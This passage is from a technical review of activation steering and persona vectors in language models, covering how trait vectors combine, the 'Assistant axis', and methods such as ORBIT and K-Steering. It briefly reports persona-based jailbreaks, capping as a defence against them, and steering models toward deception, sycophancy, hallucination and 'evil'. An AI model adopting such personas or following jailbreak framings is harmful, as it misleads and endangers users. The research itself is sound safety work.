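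### Do shared heads make traits interfere?

Even if humour, passion and malice all pass through the same three heads, their vectors may not interfere much with each other. Each head in the two smaller models outputs 128 numbers, so three heads have 384 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05. That is three times the figure for the whole stream, but it is still low enough for many traits to barely overlap.

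Adding two trait vectors a and b to a head's output o is also still plain addition:

(o + a + b)W = oW + aW + bW

Trait vectors added to a head's output bypass its attention weights. The head's matrix then passes each vector into the residual stream exactly as it would alone, so any interference has to begin in later layers. Competition inside a head is more plausible when a prompt asks for two traits, because the attention weights sum to 1 and weight on the words that ask for warmth is not available for the words that ask for nervousness.

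Izawa and colleagues steered one persona at a time, so they didn't test for interference. Zeng and colleagues found that many pairs of traits combine badly, but they added the vectors to the residual stream of a different model, so their result isn't evidence that the heads cause the interference. A direct test would measure the interaction term for the same two vectors at the heads and in the residual stream. If interference were equally large in both places, the later layers would be the more likely cause.

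### Traits that a model already shows

The style view also predicts that the effect of steering depends on what the model does by default. Zeng and colleagues offer the widest survey of this, with 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait they measured the average score without steering (the baseline) and the average gain when the coefficient rose from 0 to 2.5, taking both averages across all the layers they tried. They then sorted the traits with three labels:

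- **Natural:** a baseline of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10.
- **Steerable:** a baseline below 70 and a gain of at least 10, with scores rising with the coefficient at one or more layers.
- **Intractable:** a baseline below 70 and a gain of at most 10, or no usable vector at all.

Moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels per model.

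The traits cover four areas: how a clinician talks to a patient, general style and personality, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent.

| Area (number of traits) | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
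| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

(The general row for gpt-oss-20b has only 18 traits because the model would not produce examples of "evil".)

Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, the next largest gains were in impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and over-identification with the patient. Trustworthiness gained 0.1 points, and respectfulness fell by 1.6. Among the teaching traits, playfulness was steerable in both models, while patience and gentleness were natural. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from the default behaviour produced by training.

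A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable. These included all six traits that were natural in both models. The seventh was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. This supports the idea that the models' defaults reflect what developers trained them to do, though it relies on one expert's opinion.

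The ceiling on trait scores explains part of the pattern. A vector that always added 2 to the log-odds would raise a neutral trait's score from 50 to 88, but a natural trait's score only from 95 to 99. The small gains on natural traits are therefore compatible with the building-block view.

However, a ceiling can't explain why some of gpt-oss-20b's trait scores fell sharply. Steering toward humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points on average, and steering toward emotional containment (staying calm when a patient is distressed) lowered that score by 15.4. In these cases, steering toward a trait the model already showed produced a different behaviour or made the text incoherent.

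The baselines also depend on the test questions. One question for humour is "Tell me a joke", which calls for humour from any model. Many of the agentic questions are about how the model would proceed with a stalled task, and almost any useful reply will look resourceful. A high baseline can therefore come from the prompt as much as from training. This fits the style view, in which both set the starting point, but it means that a trait can be called "natural" only relative to a set of questions.

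Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length. A coefficient of 2.5 is large, and steering that strongly in any direction may disturb a model enough to make its text seem exaggerated or factually wrong. Hyperbole and hallucination could therefore top the ranking for reasons that have little to do with the vectors for those traits. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b scored both models' answers, including its own.

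### The Assistant as the starting point

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Assistant Axis* that chat models have a default character, the helpful Assistant, and that distance from this character corresponds to a direction in activation space.

They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle. They discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role and averaged the activations from the rest into role vectors. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary, unprompted character was at the reviewer and consultant end, within 3% of the full range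 from the edge. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either edge.

The Assistant axis itself is a difference in means:

axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

In a separate analysis of 240 traits, the leading direction ran from "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" to "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm". This resembles the division that Zeng and colleagues found between traits that steer easily and traits that hardly move. The two studies used different models and questions, so the resemblance is only in the trait names, but it suggests why some traits steer more easily than others. A hyperbole vector may work so well partly because it moves the model away from the Assistant, a direction in which it can move a long way.

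Lu and colleagues tested the axis with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher or lawyer. Without steering, the models typically accepted the role but still called themselves language models. With moderate steering away from the Assistant, they stopped calling themselves that. Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when prompted to be an economist, and to be a software developer called Alex Carter when prompted to be a debugger. The steering direction doesn't encode either profession, so the role came from the prompt, and steering changed how completely the model adopted it.

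The result also varied by model. Qwen tended to produce made-up human lives, Gemma more often produced nonhuman identities, and Llama produced the two about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose, and the prompt no longer determined the content. Even in its best example, then, the style view holds only over a limited range of steering strengths.

The starting point can move during a single conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations per topic, with up to 15 turns each. Replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance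 in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient therefore acts on a starting point that changes from one message to the next.

Their remedy, activation capping, takes this into account. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the model's stream h becomes

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the stream falls short of the threshold τ on the Assistant side, the formula adds exactly the shortfall; otherwise it changes nothing. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests) by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. This shows that a correction can work when its size depends on the context. It doesn't prove that the size has to vary, because steering toward the Assistant by a fixed amount also reduced harmful answers.

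The axis is a coarse description of character. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also think a single linear direction probably misses part of what the Assistant is. On ordinary chat data, all the persona directions together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax, which is roughly the separation the style view assumes.

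### Generous words and generous choices

A trait score can't easily separate a change in style from a change in substance, because both appear in the text the judge scores. Games with money can separate the two because a dollar amount has no tone. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and added them at layer 20 while the model played.

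In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average. With the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3, it gave up to $55. As the coefficient rose from −3 to 3, uses of the word "utility" fell from 1.5 to 0.02 per answer, while uses of "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1. The larger gifts count against the narrowest version of the style view, which holds that steering changes only how the model justifies its choice.

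The model's unprompted answers in these games scored about as low on altruism as its answers to prompts that encouraged self-interest. It therefore had little room to become more selfish, and negative coefficients had weak effects. Coefficients below −2 even increased the sums it offered in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not lie on the same line in activation space.

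In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and had to decide how much to pay in compensation. As the altruism coefficient rose from 0 to 5, the judge's rating tripled but the payment rose by only half. Sun and Zhang take this to mean that steering changed what the model said more than what it did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the payment was capped at $100 and may have had less room to grow than the rating. Coefficients that high also made the answers less coherent.

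The ratings and the choices separated more clearly for forgiveness. In a trust game, one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Sun and Zhang told the model that the other player had betrayed it before. As the forgiveness coefficient rose, GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. At high coefficients, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent cautious sums of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and to focus on what it might gain by investing. Choices also became less forgiving in a game about costly punishment and in one about choosing a partner.

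One possible reason is how they defined the trait. Their description of forgiveness includes being willing to restore trust after someone has broken it, and a small, careful payment is one way to do that. The vector may have captured talk of repairing relationships, which in this game means being cautious. Either way, an experimenter who had only the judge's ratings would have reported that the vector worked in every game. The same doubt applies whenever studies measure a trait only by rating prose, and most of the evidence for additivity comes from such studies.

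Sun and Zhang tested one small model and used GPT-4.1-mini both to rate the answers and to extract the choices from them. The choices are probably more reliable than the ratings, because extracting a dollar figure is less prone to error than rating kindness.

### Is "style" a fair name?

The word "style" fits humour, passion and hyperbole well. For example, a recycling guide can gain some jokes and keep the same instructions. The word fits hallucination badly, because making up facts changes what the model tells the reader. Sycophancy is in between. Praise is a matter of style, but Izawa and colleagues' definition also includes adapting views to match the user's, even when this makes the answer less accurate. Their "loser" prompts tell the model to recommend giving up early, which changes the content of the advice.

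Evidence from the dictator game suggests that altruism isn't a style either. Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about another player's generosity more than the ordinary altruism vector did, and a prediction is part of an answer's content. Lu and colleagues also found a change in content. When asked about disrupting environmentally harmful businesses, Llama recommended vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts when they steered it toward the Assistant.

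A defender of the style view could answer that such vectors change the character who is speaking, and that different characters choose differently. This describes the dictator game reasonably well, but it gives up the claim that the prompt largely fixes what the model writes. The remaining claim, that a vector's effect depends on the starting point, has better support. Someone who holds the building-block view can accept much of it by adding a ceiling or a curved response to each trait. Only changes that curvature can't explain, such as the fall in humour when gpt-oss-20b is steered toward humour, distinguish the two views.

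Honesty is harder to classify because the experiments have hardly changed it. Both of Zeng and colleagues' models were already near the top of the scale for trustworthiness and ethical behaviour without steering, so pushing them further toward those traits reveals little about what the vectors control. Subtracting the vectors would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues used only positive coefficients. Honesty would count as a style if a less trustworthy model gave the same facts in a shiftier tone, but not if it began to state falsehoods.

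## The view that steering tests the method more than the representation

When two trait vectors fail to combine, the problem may be in the model or in the vectors. On the method view, researchers can rarely tell which from current experiments, so a failed sum is weak evidence against the building-block view or for the style view. Feng and colleagues' carelessness vector, for example, worked well at layer 20 but poorly at layer 15. A researcher who had tried only layer 15 might have wrongly concluded that the model has no usable direction for carelessness.

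On this view, a vector can also steer well without being the direction the model itself uses for the trait.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath give the formal argument for this view in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call a steering vector identifiable if an experimenter could distinguish it from every vector pointing in another direction by observing and changing the activations at one layer and seeing the resulting outputs. They prove that steering vectors are not identifiable when the pushes are small.

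The proof is short. Near the unsteered activation, the logits o change roughly in proportion to the push:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the stream. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ produce the same output. The same is true if v₀ is replaced by any multiple of it, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The directions with no effect make up the null space of J.

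Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: the network is smooth enough for J to exist almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and steering has some effect. They also need J to have a null space, which they support with earlier work on large networks. They leave larger pushes, where the linear approximation fails, to future work. The proof also treats the null space as the same for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt. A direction that does nothing on one prompt may do something on another, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ lies in the null space for all of them.

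The proof alone can't explain a failed sum. Where the linear approximation holds, J(a + b) = Ja + Jb, so the effects of any two vectors on the logits add exactly. The sum can fail when the vectors have components in the null space and the model's response to those components is curved. For example, suppose the stream has only three coordinates, x, y and z, all zero on an ordinary prompt, and the nervousness of the text is x − yz.

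| Steering | Nervousness with vector (1, 0, 0) | Nervousness with vector (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nervousness vector alone | 1 | 1 |
| Warmth vector (0, 0, 1) alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The two nervousness vectors are indistinguishable when used alone, because y has no effect while z is zero. Once the warmth vector raises z, the second nervousness vector stops working. An experimenter using the first would therefore report perfect additivity, while one using the second would report complete interference, for the same model and the same two traits. A prompt that set z to 1 would also disable the second vector, making it look unreliable.

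### How much the experiments support the proof

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They steered with a trait vector, then with the same vector plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in both sets of texts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen over ten random vectors.

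This result is less impressive than it sounds because the random vectors had length 1, so adding one would barely have changed the trait vector if the trait vector was much longer. Another test used a random vector as long as the trait vector and measured the change in logits. A vector in the null space would not have moved the logits at all, but adding this one moved them 54% to 105% as far as steering had, depending on the trait and model.

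Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were 27% to 53% smaller than the shifts from replacing the trait vector with a random one. But a replacement both removes the old effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are unrelated and equal in size, adding alone should produce a shift about 29% smaller, by Pythagoras's theorem. The figures for Qwen, 27% to 33%, are close to this.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space has a similar weakness. They counted the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts, found about 60 in Llama, and treated nearly all the remaining 4,000 or so as inert. They used one activation per prompt, so the count could not have exceeded 200. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also affect the output strongly, and they acknowledge that they didn't check this.

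Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores were close, with d never above 0.26. This could mean that quite different vectors can have the same effect, but the scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect. It is reasonable to suspect this for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. In a test with several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the spread by which d is divided, so it isn't an obvious reason for a large value.

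The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that vectors with clearly different effects on the logits can receive similar trait scores. This is still enough to support the method view, because most steering studies report little besides trait scores.

### Vectors that cancel or drown each other out

If the steering method is at fault, a better method should help. Several groups have kept the basic idea of steering but changed how they make or combine the vectors, and each change suggests a different reason why simply adding the vectors fails.

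One reason is that when two steering vectors are not orthogonal, adding one changes the push along the other. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared difference-in-means vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine similarity was −0.45 for concise and expert, and 0.46 for casual and empathetic. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the concise vector to the expert vector leaves a push of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along the expert direction. Adding empathetic to casual gives a push of 1.46 along the casual direction, which may be too strong.

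Unequal vector lengths make this worse. Ghasemi and colleagues found that, in a set of personality traits, the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors had that length ratio and a cosine of −0.45, adding both would push the residual stream backwards along the shorter one, since 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26.

This kind of cancellation is not interference if each vector weakens the other trait by the same amount when used alone as it does in the mixture. The building-block view can therefore predict a disappointing mixture.

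ORBIT replaces the sum with a rotation. For each trait, Ghasemi and colleagues take the plane spanned by the difference in means and the main remaining direction in which their paired examples differ. They merge the planes of all the chosen traits into one subspace. At each token, they check which trait directions the stream currently points away from, and combine those into a target direction t of length 1, giving more weight to the traits that the stream opposes most. They then turn the part of the stream inside the subspace, h_in, to face the target:

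h′ = ‖h_in‖ t + h_rest

The rotation keeps the length of h_in and changes nothing outside the subspace. An optional extra push helps with traits that are initially weak.

They tested ORBIT on every combination of up to three traits from a set of five: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 0 to 10. The average ratings for Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Traits steered at once | No steering | Plain sum | ORBIT |
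|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Two | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Three | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

With three traits, the plain sum gains 0.41 points over no steering and ORBIT gains 1.83. But ORBIT also gains twice as much as the plain vector when there is only one trait, so part of its advantage doesn't come from how it combines traits. That part may come from rotating the stream at every layer, as Ghasemi and colleagues do. Researchers usually add vectors at only a few layers because repeated additions damage the text. The unsteered ratings also rise across the rows, even though each trait appears equally often in every row. They should not rise unless the judge's rating of one trait depends on which others it has to rate.

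ORBIT did less well with tones. With three tones at once, the plain sum had a slightly higher average rating in two of the three models. But ORBIT was more balanced, and its score stayed above zero in all the main tests on a measure that is positive only when every targeted attribute improves.

ORBIT reuses the difference-in-means directions, so its success suggests that those directions were adequate and that the problem was adding them at fixed strengths. This is compatible with the building-block view. However, the correction at each token depends on where the residual stream already points, which is what a supporter of the style view would recommend.

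### Vectors trained on a stream that others have moved

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trace the failure to the way researchers make the vectors. Each trait's vector is added at its own layer, so a neuroticism vector made from unsteered activations may act on activations that an extraversion vector has already shifted, and it may no longer point in the right direction.

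Their remedy, Sequential Adaptive Steering, takes each vector from a linear classifier that separates high from low examples of a trait. They train the first classifier as usual. They train the second on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the first vector, and each later one in the same way, using all the earlier vectors. The random shifts carry no information about the trait being learned, so the classifier learns not to rely on them, and the vectors end up closer to perpendicular.

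Hoppe and colleagues tried to give Llama-3-8B-Instruct high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. They had GPT-4 score each trait from 1 to 5. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
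| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| The same, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Separately trained vectors badly damaged the text and hardly moved the traits, while sequentially trained ones moved all three traits in the intended direction. The choice of layers also mattered, since sequential training at the wrong layers achieved almost nothing (last row).

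This repair supports the building-block view more than ORBIT does, because the final step is still to add fixed vectors. Hoppe and colleagues conclude that traits can be stacked if their interference is managed. But this comparison covers only one personality profile, and the model had to describe itself in short sentences. Those descriptions may not match how it behaves. The comparison also lacks scores for each vector alone at the same strengths, so the interaction term remains unknown.

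The result may not reflect how the model represents the traits, because the training pushes the vectors toward right angles whether or not the model keeps the traits apart. If extraversion and openness overlap inside the model, the new vectors won't show that overlap. They may therefore describe the model less accurately, even if they steer it better.

### Directions that depend on the input

A third possibility is that no fixed vector is right for every prompt. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trained a small nonlinear network to recognise six tones from a model's activations. Their method, K-Steering, moves an activation a in the direction that most increases the network's outputs for the target tones:

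a′ = a − α∇L

The loss L falls as those outputs rise, and its gradient ∇L depends on the activation a, so the push varies between prompts. With a single step, the method still averages the directions for the target tones, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, but it computes each direction from the current activation. With several smaller steps, the push toward one tone can also change the later direction for another.

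Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with the average of the difference-in-means vectors. They used a second network, trained on the model's last layer, to estimate how likely each tone was. With one target tone in OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised the tone's probability by 0.37 and the averaged vectors raised it by 0.11. The increases were 0.21 and 0.13 with two tones, and 0.09 and 0.04 with three.

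Both methods seem to weaken as tones are added, but much of this apparent decline may come from how the effect is measured. The probabilities of the six tones sum to 1, so three target tones can't average more than one third. Without steering, their average over all combinations is one sixth. If the figures are averages over the target tones, the largest possible gain is therefore 0.83 for one tone but only 0.17 for three. K-Steering achieves 44% of the possible gain with one tone and 54% with three, so on this reading it doesn't weaken.

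The advantage over plain vectors is also less certain than it looks from these numbers. Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the texts in the 15 cases where the network's scores for the two methods differed most, and it agreed with the network about which method was better in 10. For three attributes at once, it chose the averaged vectors in three of five cases. When Oozeer and colleagues steered toward one debating style and away from another at all layers instead of one, they found "no clear winner".

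Ghasemi and colleagues also tested K-Steering, and in their 18 comparisons the plain sum scored higher 17 times and tied once. The two groups disagree even about the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, on largely the same set of tones. To score steering, one group mainly used a network that reads activations, and the other used a language model that rates text. If the ranking of two steering methods can reverse between studies, a low score for a combination of traits is weak evidence of how the model represents them.

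### Concepts that only seemed unsteerable

Steering sometimes fails even with a single vector, before any are combined. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512-concept benchmark as Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They compared prompts that begin with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage, with prompts that lack it. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took activations from one of four tokens at the end of the prompt, all part of the formatting that introduces the model's reply.

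The results depended heavily on the choice of token. Steering with the first of the four tokens worked for 74.5% of the fears in the benchmark, while steering with each of the other three worked for between 9% and 13%. For moods, the first token was the worst choice, at 72.5%, and the third reached 99%. A researcher who followed a fixed rule for choosing the token could have concluded that the model represents moods, but not fears, as directions.

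At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues used the token that attends most to the instruction, on the assumption that it carries most of the concept. This raised overall success to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the token that the earlier study had used. They then replaced the usual labels, 1 for prompts with the instruction and 0 for prompts without it, with the token's attention to the instruction. The new labels reflect that an instruction to be afraid of snakes should matter more to a question about fears than to one about the colour of the sky. Their full method, which also selects layers by attention, succeeded for about 95% of the concepts.

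These tests show that steering can fail because of a choice as small as which formatting token to read. For example, a trait that Zeng and colleagues label "intractable" may be intractable only under one extraction method. All the tests steered toward one concept at a time, so they don't show whether better vectors also add together better.

### What drives a task and what stays the same

The repairs improve control, but they don't show whether a model has a stable representation that ordinary steering misses. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for one directly. They studied relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", instead of character traits. Their prompts gave a few worked examples of a relation and then a new word to apply it to. They presented the same seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in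 another language, and multiple choice.

They built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For function vectors, they chose heads by their effect on the answer. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. For concept vectors, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats.

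In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the two procedures' top five heads never overlapped. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 even when the relations differed, so the format shaped them more than the relation did. Concept vectors clustered by relation but kept some trace of format.

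Opiełka and colleagues then steered with both kinds of vector. Their prompt to Llama-3.1-70B mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows how the vectors for "opposite" changed this.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
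|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The concept vectors show that the model has a general representation of opposites. Someone who tested only the function vector from multiple-choice prompts might have concluded that it has none, because that vector made the model start a multiple-choice answer.

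The heads that drive the model's reply probably differ from those that are stable across formats because a reply has to take a particular form. To reply in French or pick option (b), the model must produce specific tokens, so the heads that drive the reply have to encode the language or layout as well as the relation. Heads that encode only the relation are stable across formats but don't determine the next token. Opiełka and colleagues also found that concept vectors do little when the prompt contains no examples of the relation, which fits this explanation. They conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present.

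If traits work in the same way, a trait vector that researchers select for its effect on the score will resemble a function vector. It may encode the format of the system prompts and questions that produced it, and fail on other inputs even though the model represents the trait consistently. That would support the method view but would be a problem for the building-block view, which expects the direction that consistently represents a trait to also be the one that steers it. A vector that can only strengthen what the prompt has started also seems to fit the style view. Results on relations such as "opposite" can't settle the question for traits, and Opiełka and colleagues didn't try adding vectors for two relations.

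### Asking in words

A researcher can also ask a model for a trait in a prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and a judge gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

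In steering, prompting averaged 0.894 and difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.239. The gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the vectors scored 0.322 at one layer and 0.158 at another. Yet when the same vectors were used to tell a text with the concept from one without it, they ranked the pair correctly about 94% of the time, as well as any other method in the study. Linear classifiers detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, at 0.098. As with the concept vectors, a direction that detects a concept accurately can be a poor way to produce it.

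Prompting doesn't always outperform steering. Feng and colleagues' vectors beat a prompt that named the trait with one adjective, which is a weaker baseline than a prompt written for the purpose. Kang and colleagues' combinations did better than their prompt baselines in some cases and worse in others. Wu and colleagues tested concepts one at a time, many of them narrow topics, so their results don't directly show that prompts combine traits better than vectors do.

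A model may combine two traits easily when prompted but fail when steered, because a fixed steering vector pushes every token toward both traits, including tokens where neither belongs. A model prompted to be warm and nervous can instead put the warmth in the greeting and the nervousness in the apology. Success with a prompt would not prove that the model combines two separate representations, though, because it may have learned about warm, nervous people as a type.

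### Whether the view can be refuted

Critics can object that if every failure counts against the method, no experiment could ever count against the model. When vectors fail to add, the cause might be the wrong layer, token, strength or rule of combination, and there will always be another one to try.

Supporters of this view also can't treat the success of ORBIT or Sequential Adaptive Steering as proof that the model's traits were already combinable, because they accept that a vector can work without being the model's own direction for a trait. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues' near-perfect sum of inventive and nervous is somewhat weaker evidence.

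A testable version of the view predicts that interference depends on the steering method. If researchers change how they make or combine the vectors while keeping each trait equally strong on its own, the interaction term for a given pair should change too. Pairs that fail under one method should often succeed under another, and prompts that ask for both traits should usually produce both.

Interference that stays the same across methods and judges would count against this view. Suppose researchers chose trait pairs in advance, combined the traits by difference in means, sequential training, K-Steering and prompting, and had both human raters and a language model judge the results. If warmth and nervousness interfered by about the same amount every time, on the same prompts, while other pairs added every time, the best explanation would be the model rather than the steering method. A defender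 of the view could still suspect a flaw common to all four methods, but would then have to identify it and show that the two traits add without it.

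## How far the effects of several vectors add

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of combined steering in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward five tendencies: short-sightedness, wealth seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They then gave the model two-option questions and counted how often it chose the option that matched the tendency.

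The first method merged the five vectors into one. Its eight versions differed in whether the vectors were summed or averaged, whether the coefficients were tuned or equal, and whether the result was added or subtracted. Only short-sightedness still moved substantially in the intended direction. Wealth seeking hardly moved, and opposition to immigration usually moved the wrong way.

Injecting each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking responded about as strongly as when each vector was used alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy had not responded even when its vector was the only one used.

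van der Weij and colleagues suggest that separate injection disturbs each behaviour less, whereas merging changes the direction of the push. However, additions to the residual stream persist, so by layer 15 the stream has received all five vectors either way. The two methods also had unequal chances to succeed. The researchers tried 81 overall strengths for separate injection but only the eight fixed versions of the merged vector, and the averaged versions gave each vector a fifth of its usual strength. Some of the advantage of separate layers may therefore come from better-chosen strengths.

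### Two to four writing styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of vectors on a larger scale in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 36 vectors for writing styles such as sarcasm, rhyme and a liking for emojis. When they steered for one style at a time, the average trait score was about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. They then steered with two vectors at once and compared each trait's score with its single-vector score.

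| Method | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized: remove the second vector's overlap with the first, then add both | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers: add each vector at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean: average the vectors at their tuned coefficients | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm: scale both to length 1 and average, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
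| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits, by 22% to 52% of the single-vector score. The three methods that use tuned coefficients also produced text that scored below 75 for coherence, which the researchers count as incoherent.

These three methods are identical when two vectors have different best layers. Subbiah and colleagues can't average or orthogonalize such vectors at a single layer, so they inject each one at its own layer instead. The losses in the first three rows are therefore similar partly because the methods treat some pairs the same way. None of the five rows is a plain sum at one layer, which would be the natural baseline for judging whether orthogonalizing helps.

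The researchers then added as many as four vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries, and GPT-4o rated each style from −2 to 2. With every method, the ratings fell as the number of vectors rose. With four vectors, the average rating was zero or below for most methods.

Under the unit-norm method, by contrast, coherence rose as the researchers added vectors, because the steering became weaker. The method multiplies the average of the scaled vectors by a fixed coefficient, so each of four vectors gets half the strength that each of two vectors gets. If the vectors are orthogonal, the total push also shrinks, by about 29% between two vectors and four. Weaker steering should produce more coherent text with less of each trait, as the researchers found. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient with each added vector.

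### Dilution and interference

A trait is diluted when it weakens because its vector received a smaller coefficient. Interference occurs when the other vector changes how the trait responds to the coefficient its own vector received. Feng and colleagues' scores for the inventive and nervous vectors show how easily the two can be confused.

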